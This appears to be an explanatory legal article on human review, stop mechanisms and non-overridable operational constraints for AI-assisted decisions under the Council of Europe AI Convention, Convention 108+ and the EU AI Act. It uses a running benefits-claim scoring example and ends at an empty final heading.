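# Human review before and after AI-assisted decisions, and operational constraints a system cannot override

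## AI-assisted decisions and the four kinds of safeguard

Government agencies, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview. An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person, or an action, that an AI system takes itself or substantially informs. Laws and treaties now set safeguards for these decisions. A person checks the decision before or after it takes effect, someone can stop the running system, and the system works within limits it cannot change. The person affected may also have a right to contest the outcome.

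Much of that list appears in two consecutive sentences of the Explanatory Report to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) covers AI systems that take or substantially inform "decisions impacting on human rights". The procedural guarantees for those decisions should include human oversight, including "ex ante or ex post review" by a person. Where appropriate, oversight should also guarantee "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", a system that responds to its human operator, and overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

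Human oversight, the widest of these terms, covers any arrangement that lets people monitor, correct or stop an AI system in use. In ex ante review, or review before effect, a person examines an individual decision before it has any consequence. In ex post review, or review after effect, a person examines the decision when it already has consequences and can still change it. The drafters joined the two with "or", so a state that provides only review after effect has not obviously departed from the text. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, uses "ex-ante" differently in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). There it refers to oversight before a system is deployed, whereas paragraph 103 concerns a single decision.

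A built-in operational constraint is a limit on what a system can do that the system cannot change or bypass, whatever it outputs. A person overrides a system by replacing or reversing its output, whereas a system would override a constraint by acting outside it. Responsiveness to the operator means that the system stops or changes course when the person supervising it tells it to. The last requirement concerns the overseers. For example, a clerk ordered never to depart from the system's proposal lacks authority, however carefully the clerk reads the file. The commentary qualifies these safeguards with "should", "for instance" and "where appropriate", and it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

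### A claim for rent support

Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 claims for rent support each week. An AI system reads each claim form and the claimant's income records, then gives the claim a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely the claimant is to qualify. The system proposes granting claims that score 50 or above and refusing the rest. In a typical week it proposes 300 refusals. One is for a cleaner whose hours change from month to month and whose claim scores 41.

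The 41 is a score, "refuse" is a recommendation, and the decision is the agency's refusal, which leaves the cleaner without the money. A cut-off that somebody chose turns the score into a recommendation. With a cut-off of 40, the same 41 would have produced a proposal to grant. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers systems of all these types, since *Article 3* lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" among the outputs that make something an AI system.

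If the software sends a refusal letter without anyone looking at it, the decision is fully automated. If a caseworker reads the software's proposal and decides, the decision is partly automated, and the software counts as decision support. This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. The EDPS gives the example of HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Some researchers call this quasi-automation. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should presume that the system is deciding and oversee it accordingly.

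The law also needs names for the people and bodies involved. The company that developed the rent-support system and sells it is the provider. The agency, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. An agency that commissioned the system and put it into service under its own name would be both. The operator is whoever runs or supervises the system at the time, here a duty manager. The reviewer is the caseworker who examines individual claims, and the cleaner is the affected person. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines "operator" more broadly, to cover providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant this when they wrote of a system "responsive to the human operator", since an importer, for example, does not run the system.

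A person could stand at any of four points in the agency's process:

- **When the agency and the provider set the system's limits.** They could give the software no means of sending a refusal, so that it can only grant a claim or pass it on. Or they could hold back for a caseworker every claim in which the declared income differs from the tax record.
- **Between the proposal and the letter.** The caseworker opens the cleaner's file, sees that the system treated one busy month as her usual income, and grants the claim. She never learns how close she came to a refusal.
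- **After the letter.** The caseworker finds the same mistake and reverses the refusal, but by then the cleaner may have missed a month's rent.
- **At a live monitor.** The duty manager reads nobody's file. He watches totals, and when the share of refusals doubles between Monday and Tuesday he halts the system, because a feed of income data has probably broken.

The EDPS warns against assuming that a good system will pass unclear cases to a person unprompted, because a system can detect high uncertainty and carry on regardless, particularly if nobody built an explicit mechanism for handing over. Its briefing gives the example of a welfare system, which should alert a person when income records conflict with declared income, or when a claimant suffers hardship that no document records. Designers can guarantee the handover in the first situation, because a few lines of ordinary code can compare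 the two income figures and hold the claim, whatever the score. No such comparison can detect undocumented hardship, so the agency depends on the AI system's own output to flag the case, or on the claimant to speak up.

### From the White Paper to paragraph 103

The same four points appear in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020 to set out options for an EU law. The Commission meant them only for high-risk applications. It called the list non-exhaustive and wrote that the right type and degree of oversight would depend on the system's intended use and its possible effects on people. It also gave an example of each form.

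The example of prior validation, where an output has no effect until a person has reviewed and approved it, was the refusal of an application for social security benefits. The example of later review, where the output takes effect at once and a person can intervene afterwards, was the refusal of a credit card application. The example of live monitoring was a driverless car with a stop button or procedure for a human to use when they judge that the car is not operating safely. The example of constraints imposed "in the design phase" was also a driverless car, which must stop operating in low visibility, when its sensors may become less reliable, or must keep a certain distance from the vehicle ahead in any conditions.

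The benefits example is slightly stricter than the rule it illustrates. The rule requires a person to review and validate the system's output, so a caseworker could approve a refusal drafted by the system. In the example, a refusal "may be taken by a human only". On that wording, the rent-support system could grant claims, but a caseworker would have to make any refusal decision, not just approve the system's. The European Commission did not explain why refusing a benefit requires human involvement beforehand, while refusing a credit card requires it only afterwards. The emphasis on effects suggests the reason may be that someone refused a credit card can usually wait for a correction, while someone refused rent support may lose their home in the meantime.

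Of the two driving constraints, the low-visibility rule ends the car's operation altogether, while the distance rule restricts how it drives. A benefits system can have both types of limit. The agency might suspend all automated proposals when the income data are more than a week old, and separately cap the amount the system can grant without a caseworker.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not repeat the four-part list in its recital on human oversight. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purposes ahead of its articles.) The recital omitted prior validation and later review, but it made the design constraint stricter. Where the White Paper had described only operational constraints imposed on the system, the recital required, where appropriate, constraints that the system itself could not override. The same sentence required the system to be responsive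 to the human operator and overseers to be competent, trained and authorised.

That sentence went unchanged through three years of negotiation and is now in *Recital 73* of the Act. The lawmakers added that high-risk systems should include mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", or whether to stop the system. They also added a rule for certain biometric identification systems, which match a person's face or another bodily feature against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. This amounts to review before effect, though only for one kind of system, and the lawmakers left room for exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act's operative rules on oversight are in *Article 14*.

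Paragraph 103 has almost the same sentence, with "built-in" for "in-built" and "the artificial intelligence system" for "the system". The Council of Europe lists the AI Act among the texts that the negotiators took into account, so the sentence almost certainly comes from the Act, even though no footnote cites it. The origin of the sentence on ex ante and ex post review is less certain. It matches the first half of the White Paper's list, but the Council does not list the White Paper among those texts, and the idea of checking an official decision before or after it takes effect is much older than AI policy.

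Under the EU's *Recital 73*, the provider has to identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market. The Council of Europe's convention addresses states, and paragraph 103 names no company or agency that must do the work. For the rent-support system, the company that built it would be responsible under the recital, while under paragraph 103 a government would decide whether that company, the agency or both should build the limits.

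### What the person is there for

Legal scholars widely agree that people should keep control of automation, as Koulu observes in *Human Control over Automation* (2020), but for different reasons. Some value human control as a means to another end, such as giving liability law a person to hold responsible, while others consider human participation indispensable in itself. The first kind of reason no longer applies once something else achieves that end better.

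The most familiar instrumental reason for human review is to catch errors. The EDPS describes human involvement as a safeguard against bias and misclassification, but warns that the mere presence of a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. Suppose the rent-support system gets 50 of the week's 1,000 claims wrong, and 40 of those errors fall among the 200 claims that score closest to the cut-off, 100 on each side. An agency that cares only about errors should send those 200 claims to its caseworkers, who could at best correct 40 of the 50 errors while reviewing a fifth of the claims. Half of the claims they review would be proposed grants, and waiting for complaints would be a poor substitute for reviewing these, since people are unlikely to complain about a benefit granted by mistake.

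Review meant to protect dignity requires a different set of files from review meant to catch errors. The Council of Europe calls human dignity and individual autonomy foundational values that AI can damage. In the legal literature that Koulu surveys, Mireille Hildebrandt argues for protecting what is "incalculable or incomputable about individual persons", and considers it vital that people subject to automation can contest the result. On this view, the cleaner has a claim to a human hearing even if the system scored her correctly. A caseworker would need to consider all 300 proposed refusals, including those with no chance of success, but could ignore the grants. Only 100 of those refusals are also in the set chosen to catch errors. If the caseworkers have time for 200 files a week, the agency cannot fully serve both purposes, and a promise of "human review" does not specify which one it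 has chosen.

Accountability requires an identifiable person or body to answer for the outcome, but it may not require anyone to read the cleaner's file. For many mistakes, whoever chose the cut-off or accepted the system from the provider should answer. Having a caseworker sign every refusal can even weaken accountability by shifting blame to someone who had no say in how the system works. The EDPS similarly cautions that adding a human should not become a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

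Legitimacy is what entitles the agency to expect people to accept its decisions. Koulu cites John Danaher's argument that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them. A caseworker who approves a score that neither she nor the claimant can interpret adds little legitimacy. Publishing the eligibility rules and the cut-off, consulting claimants before setting them, and giving the cleaner reasons she can dispute would all add more. Most of that work happens during design or after the decision, and much less happens just before the letter goes out.

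Koulu is sceptical of the whole approach. She argues that EU policy documents called for human oversight without taking account of earlier research on how people work with machines, which had already shown the shortcomings of human control over automation. Her objection applies most strongly to the instrumental reasons for review. If the caseworker regularly misses the system's mistakes, review has failed as a way of catching errors, but the cleaner may still have had her hearing if the caseworker listened and was free to decide in her favour.

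## What the Council of Europe's AI treaty requires

Paragraph 103 comments on Article 15 of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature. Neither Article 15 nor any other article mentions human oversight, and the treaty uses "oversight" only to mean the supervision of AI in general. To work out whether a state must put a caseworker between the rent-support system and the cleaner, one has to rely on three short articles, a non-binding commentary, and wider human rights law. As of mid-2026, the treaty had only one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force.

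### Articles 8, 14 and 15

Article 8 obliges each party (a state, or the EU, that the treaty binds) to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk. The Council of Europe's commentary lists many possible forms of oversight, including audits, certification schemes, ethical guidelines and supervisory authorities, but only encourages parties to include human oversight. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, distinguishes the institutional supervision covered by Article 8 from human oversight, in which a person reviews, validates or overrules individual outputs. A yearly audit of the rent-support system could therefore satisfy Article 8 even if no one read individual claims.

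Article 14 requires parties to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, but only to the extent that their international obligations already require remedies. Where a system could "significantly affect human rights", the party must also ensure that relevant information about it is recorded, provided to the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, provided to the people affected. That information must be enough for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. This is the most useful part of the treaty for the cleaner, who could hardly dispute a score of 41 without learning that the system had treated one busy month as her usual income. But Article 14 does not require a person to decide her complaint.

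When an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights", Article 15 requires parties to ensure that the people affected have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", in accordance with applicable international and domestic law. The article's second paragraph requires parties to seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people using chatbots and similar systems know they are dealing with a machine.

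The treaty leaves two thresholds to its parties. Each party decides whether a given system significantly affects human rights, and the specific duties in Articles 14 and 15 apply only to systems that do. Each party also defines "substantially informed" for itself, as long as the definition is consistent with human rights law. A state would struggle to argue that rent support falls below the first threshold, because the commentary lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses that could lead to human rights violations. States have much more room in defining "substantially informed". Suppose two states use the same rent-support system, and caseworkers in each depart from 3 of the 300 refusals it proposes each week. One state treats every refusal as substantially informed because departures are so rare. The other considers only whether a caseworker opened the file, and treats the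 refusals as the caseworkers' own decisions. The cleaner could demand an explanation of her score in the first state and possibly not in the second. The EDPS's presumption about staff who rely heavily on a system would support the first approach, but the treaty does not require it.

### "Should", "for instance" and "where appropriate"

Paragraph 103 comes closest to filling the gap in Article 15, and its three qualifiers weaken it in different ways.

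The convention's articles use "shall", the usual treaty word for a duty. Paragraph 103 of the commentary uses "should", which Amoroso takes as a clear sign that human oversight is the preferred way to carry out Article 15 but is not mandatory. The paragraph also introduces human oversight with "for instance", which makes it one example of an effective guarantee, so a party could offer another, such as a duty to give detailed reasons. Amoroso notes that the commentary gives no other example and infers that the drafters regarded human oversight as the main safeguard. That is a fair inference, but it does not make human oversight mandatory.

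"Where appropriate" applies only to the second sentence, on built-in constraints, responsiveness to the operator, and overseers with competence, training and authority. The qualifier makes sense for constraints, since one that suits a driverless car may be pointless in a translation tool, but it makes less sense for overseers. Read literally, the sentence would let a party provide human review but decide that giving reviewers authority to change anything was not appropriate. The word "effective" in Article 15 conflicts with that reading, because a review that cannot change the outcome is not much of a guarantee.

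Even without the qualifiers, the explanatory report's commentary would have limited legal weight. For interpreting treaties, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties distinguishes between a treaty's context, which always counts, and supplementary means, which can only confirm a reading or help when the text is ambiguous, obscure or leads to an unreasonable result. According to Amoroso, an explanatory report can be part of the context if government experts wrote it and no party objected. This report would probably have qualified, but it states at the outset that it is not an authoritative interpretation, so Amoroso places it among the supplementary means. It can still help a court interpret the phrase "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", which is open enough to count as ambiguous.

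### How the right to human review left the text

Early plans for the treaty included a right to human review. In December 2020, the committee studying whether a treaty was feasible listed human control and oversight among the principles that existing law did not explicitly secure. A year later, as Amoroso recounts, it recommended that the treaty at least entitle people to human review of any public-sector decision that an AI system had made or helped to make.

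The first full text followed on 30 June 2022. Article 7 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022) contained a right to human review wherever a system substantially informed or took decisions affecting a person's human rights, legal rights and interests. It also obliged parties to offer, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human alongside or instead of an AI system. Domestic law was to govern the exercise of these rights, and states could restrict them for reasons including national security and the country's economic well-being.

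The revised draft of January 2023 (Council of Europe, 2023) kept the right to human review but dropped "legal rights and interests", so the right would apply only to decisions affecting human rights and fundamental freedoms. This matters to someone refused a benefit, because the refusal plainly affects a legal right but may not affect a human right.

The next version dropped the right. Article 14 of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, provided only for "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", a phrase that remains in the treaty. The draft kept the option of dealing with a human. An asterisk marks the article as a proposal by the committee's chair, prepared with the secretariat's help, that the committee had not yet discussed. The chair had removed the right after the first round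 of negotiation, without a committee vote, so those who wanted it then had to argue for putting it back.

They partly succeeded. By December, the draft from the Council of Europe (2023) opened its article on safeguards with the words "Recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]". Square brackets in a negotiating text mark disputed wording, and here they surround only "oversight". But such an introductory phrase creates no duty, and the option of dealing with a human had already been removed. In March 2024 the introductory phrase was removed too, and Article 15 in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights* (2024) already had its final wording.

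On 13 March 2024, two days before the negotiators submitted their draft, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for an "explicit safeguard" of the right to human review of automated decisions. In April the legal affairs committee of the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments, proposed adding a reference to "human review" to the first paragraph of Article 15 (Ævarsdóttir, 2024, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights*). According to Amoroso, the full Assembly backed the proposal unanimously. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, adopted the treaty on 17 May with that paragraph unchanged.

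The official record does not show who wanted the right removed, because the drafting group met in private. Ævarsdóttir attended plenary meetings for the Assembly but could not enter the drafting sessions, which only potential parties could join. She complained that the group settled some of the last compromises, particularly on the treaty's scope, too late for the plenary to analyse or debate them. Citing a 2024 Euractiv article by Bertuzzi, Amoroso reports that non-European states pressed for weaker language and that the United States opposed any binding wording on human involvement in AI decisions. Critics saw the weaker language as a concession to get the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel to sign. This account fits the sequence of drafts, but it is second-hand, and the chair's removal of the right in July 2023 could also have had other causes.

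### Does human rights law require oversight anyway?

Amoroso argues that states must ensure human oversight, while accepting that neither Article 15 nor its commentary requires it. The argument starts from states' general duty to take measures to reduce foreseeable risks to human rights. AI systems that take or substantially inform decisions create such risks, and human involvement reduces them in a way no technical safeguard can replace. Amoroso concludes that human oversight is a duty under human rights law and, by extension, under the convention, which applies this law to AI.

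The general duty to regulate dangerous activities is well established, at least in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights has long recognised it. Amoroso cites other human rights bodies with similar views. Most of the cases concern hazardous industry or environmental threats, but it would be strange if a state had to guard against a chemical plant and could ignore a system that wrongly stops people's rent support. Amoroso's claim that regulators must take "the most efficient general measures" to contain a risk is more questionable. Governments can normally choose their means, and the treaty's commentary describes the protection of human rights as an obligation of result, under which parties choose their methods. A state that contained the risk in some other way would therefore have met the duty.

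It is easy to accept that many AI systems' decisions create foreseeable risks. Amoroso lists misread context, fabricated information and deliberate manipulation of inputs. A program that scores rent claims does not invent court cases, as a text generator may, but it can misread a cleaner's income, and the agency knows this. Amoroso also finds support in Article 16, which requires parties to manage the risks of AI, and quotes its wording that adverse impacts "are adequately addressed". However, the full sentence only obliges parties to have measures that "seek to ensure" this.

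Studies of reviewers give mixed evidence on whether human involvement reduces the risk (see "How well reviewers catch a system's errors"). Amoroso expects it to help because people and machines fail differently. A person understands what an eviction is, whereas on Amoroso's account an AI system only detects statistical patterns. But reviewers can add errors as well as correct them. Suppose the agency's caseworkers check all 1,000 proposals and correct 20 of the system's 50 errors, but introduce 30 new ones by overruling correct proposals. The agency now makes 60 errors a week instead of 50. The risk to claimants' rights has still fallen if the new errors are all grants to people who do not qualify, but it has probably risen if they are refusals. Amoroso concedes much of this, and warns that time pressure, deference to superiors and fear of punishment can turn oversight into rubber-stamping.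 So the premise that human involvement reduces the risk holds at most for oversight that an organisation designs and staffs well, and any duty would have to require oversight of that kind.

The argument depends most on the claim that nothing can replace a person, since without it oversight would be one useful measure among several. This claim is also the weakest of the four. Amoroso argues that automated processes cannot replicate the distinctive features of human judgement and are unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. That is a prediction about technology, and a legal duty based on it would lose its basis if the prediction failed. Some technical measures already outperform a reviewer at particular tasks. For example, an automatic hold on claims with conflicting income figures checks every file, while a tired reviewer may miss some. Amoroso's claim is more convincing for undocumented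 hardship, where somebody has to listen to the claimant. Yet listening to her is at least partly a matter of dignity. If dignity is the real reason for human involvement, it would still apply however much technology improved, but it is a different argument from one about reducing risk. In Koulu's terms, Amoroso relies on an instrumental reason for human control, though an intrinsic one would support the conclusion more securely.

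The commentary also supports a rival reading of Article 15, that it only preserves guarantees people already have. Paragraph 103 begins by describing a duty to ensure that "existing" procedural guarantees remain available and effective when AI is involved, and paragraph 13 says the treaty is not intended to create new human rights. On this reading, a claimant who could appeal to a tribunal before the agency bought its software must still have an effective appeal, but Article 15 does not give a right to human review to someone who never had one. However, the word "existing" does not appear in Article 15, and paragraph 101 of the commentary refers to "specific new obligations". Preserving a guarantee can also require something new. A tribunal cannot hear a meaningful appeal if it receives only a score, with no account of how the system reached it, so a state may have to require explanations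 or human reviewers to keep an old right effective.

The preservation view looks closer to the text, but it does not refute Amoroso, who also derives the duty from existing human rights law. If the European Convention on Human Rights already requires human oversight of certain decisions, Article 15 preserves that requirement. The two sides disagree about what existing law requires, and a court such as the European Court of Human Rights would have to settle that. Until then, the argument supports a modest conclusion: a state that allowed an opaque system to make serious decisions, with no person able to correct them, would have trouble showing that its guarantees were effective. The argument does not establish whether the person must intervene before or after the decision takes effect.

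### The older rule in Convention 108+

Another Council of Europe treaty has a firmer rule. Convention 108+ is the 1981 convention on personal data as modernised by a 2018 protocol. Its Article 9 gives every individual a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". The right does not apply if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Individuals can also ask for the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them.

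Article 9 of Convention 108+ gives individuals a specific right that Article 15 of the AI treaty does not, but it applies to fewer decisions. If the rent-support system sends refusals by itself, the cleaner can invoke Article 9 and insist on putting her case. If a caseworker takes the system's proposal into account and then decides, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing, and she has to rely on the AI treaty's looser category of decisions that a system "substantially informed". Article 9 entitles her to have her views considered but does not explicitly say that a human must consider them, although it is hard to see what else the drafters could have meant in 2018. The commentary on Convention 108+ also carries more weight than the one on the AI treaty. As Amoroso notes, the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed it, so it forms part of the context in which courts read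 Convention 108+.

### Who has signed, and whom the treaty would bind

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the waiting period would end on 10 April and the treaty would enter into force on 1 May. The January 2023 draft required six ratifications, including four from member states.

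The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) lists 21 signatories and no ratification besides the EU's. Its latest entry is Albania's signature on 15 June 2026. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. According to that list, the treaty still needed four ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

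Several websites state otherwise. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway, among others. The Dutch list shows the United Kingdom and Norway as having signed but not ratified, and it does not include France.

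Article 3 treats public and private bodies differently, so ratification will not bind every party to the same extent. Parties must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, which covers the rent-support agency and any contractor that runs the system for it. For other private actors, such as a bank that refuses a credit card, a party only has to "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures", which according to the commentary may be administrative or even voluntary.

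Overheid.nl lists three declarations on private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do the same through the AI Act, so a bank in the EU would look to the Act for its duties. Ukraine has chosen other measures. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to declare their choice. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. The Assembly's legal affairs committee called the treatment of private actors "a significant loophole", given how many AI systems private companies develop and use, and urged all member states to choose full application.

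Article 3 also exempts activities that protect national security, provided they respect international law, and it excludes national defence entirely. States are instead discussing human control of autonomous weapons at the United Nations, in talks that Amoroso treats as a precedent for the debate on human oversight. The limits under discussion resemble the built-in constraints of paragraph 103. In 2023 the UN's expert group concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and where, for how long and at what scale it can operate. For example, a ship's defensive system might be able to fire only at incoming missiles, within five kilometres and for two hours. People would then have made the main choices before an attack that leaves no time to approve each shot. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start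 developing international rules on such weapons, according to "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

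## What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The Council of Europe's treaty lets each state choose its safeguards, whereas the EU's AI Act puts duties directly on the company that builds a system (the provider) and the body that uses it (the deployer). For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must make human oversight possible and the deployer must assign people to carry it out. The EU adopted these rules in 2024 but postponed them in July 2026, and the first of them now apply from 2 December 2027.

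### Which systems count as high-risk

*Article 6* creates two routes into the high-risk category. One covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product before it goes on sale. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude software that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

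The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the main areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The rent-support system falls under Annex III because it helps a public body decide who is eligible for a benefit.

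Classification depends on the use the provider intends, and the provider makes the first assessment. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If the sales brochure shows the product sorting benefit claims, the Commission would treat that as an intended use. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published the draft in May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February.

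Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It also covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as long as the provider does not intend them to replace or influence, "without proper human review", an assessment that a person has already completed.

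Suppose caseworkers at another agency decide every claim by hand, and a program then compares the finished decisions with last year's and flags the five most unusual. The program could qualify for the exemption if each flag sends the file back to a caseworker for another look, but not if the flag automatically reverses the decision. The caseworker must also have completed the assessment before the program is used. The rent-support system fails this condition, however careful the caseworker is, because it proposes a refusal and the caseworker then responds to it.

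The rent-support system would not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation. Scoring the cleaner's claim from her income records almost certainly fits that definition.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system does not leave that category because a person always makes the final decision, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. Human involvement changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which it works. Otherwise, a provider could escape the duty to enable oversight by promising oversight. Human control does count earlier, when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III. The Commission must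 then consider whether a person can override the system and how easily someone can reverse the outcome, as shown in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in November 2025, but lawmakers kept it in a simpler form, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Under the draft guidelines, an AI agent must qualify as a whole, so a provider cannot split it into harmless-looking steps and claim the exemption for each.

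### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. For the rent-support system, misuse plausibly includes a caseworker approving 300 refusals in an afternoon without opening a file.

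Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify oversight measures before the system goes on the market. The provider builds some into the system, "when technically feasible", and leaves others for the deployer to carry out. The rent-support company could build in a hold on every claim with conflicting income figures, and its instructions could tell the agency to have a caseworker read each proposed refusal. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

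It is unclear whether a provider may build in nothing and rely on written instructions. Article 14(3) seems to permit this, because it allows "either one or both" types of measure. But Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control the risks it cannot eliminate, and also to provide information and, where appropriate, training. A company that could easily have built the hold on conflicting income figures, but instead told caseworkers to look out for them, would struggle to justify that under Article 9.

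Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseers to do their work, "as appropriate and proportionate". Points (a) to (c) concern what they need to understand:

- Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. A caseworker should know that the rent-support system copes badly with irregular hours, and the duty manager needs figures that reveal a sudden rise in refusals.
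- Under point (b), they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
- Under point (c), they must be able to interpret the output correctly. A caseworker should know that 41 is an estimate of how likely the cleaner is to qualify, and which of her records lowered it.

Points (d) and (e) add the powers to override the system's output and to stop the system (see "How operators intervene, and when they cannot"). Article 14(5) adds the two-person check on biometric matches.

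Point (b) is the hardest for a provider to satisfy, since no company can keep a caseworker alert from a distance. The provider can warn about lapses in attention in its instructions, display the system's past error rate beside each score, or hide the score until the caseworker has recorded a first view. These measures differ greatly in cost and probably in effectiveness, and the Act does not specify which to use.

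### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the agency, as deployer, to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Forbidding caseworkers to depart from the system's proposals would be enough to breach this duty, because they would lack the necessary authority. The Act sets no minimum time per file or maximum number of files per caseworker. It leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, so a complaint about three-minute reviews would have to rely on the word "support", or on provider instructions that specify more time.

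The 2026 amendments left this duty unchanged but weakened a more general one. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The agency therefore has a weaker duty toward a clerk who uses an AI system to draft letters, but it still has to train the caseworkers who oversee a high-risk system.

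Deployers must also monitor the system. If the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to claimants' health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act). So when the share of refusals doubles overnight, the duty manager's decision to halt the system may be legally required. For a serious incident, the agency must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a run of discriminatory refusals could qualify even without physical harm.

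The agency must tell the cleaner that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about her, and Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation (see "Human review after a decision, and the right to contest it"). The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If she challenges the refusal after eight months, the record of how the system treated her busy month may no longer exist.

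*Article 27* also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. The benefits agency and a bank that scores loan applicants must both carry out the assessment. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to sift job applications does not have to, although recruitment is also on the high-risk list.

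The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms. The deployer must update the assessment when any of these elements changes. If the agency later halves the number of caseworkers, its original description of oversight is probably out of date. Since the 2026 amendments, the deployer can reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment it has already made under data protection law. The agency can write the description of oversight that Article 27 requires without measuring how many wrong refusals its caseworkers catch.

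### The missing constraint

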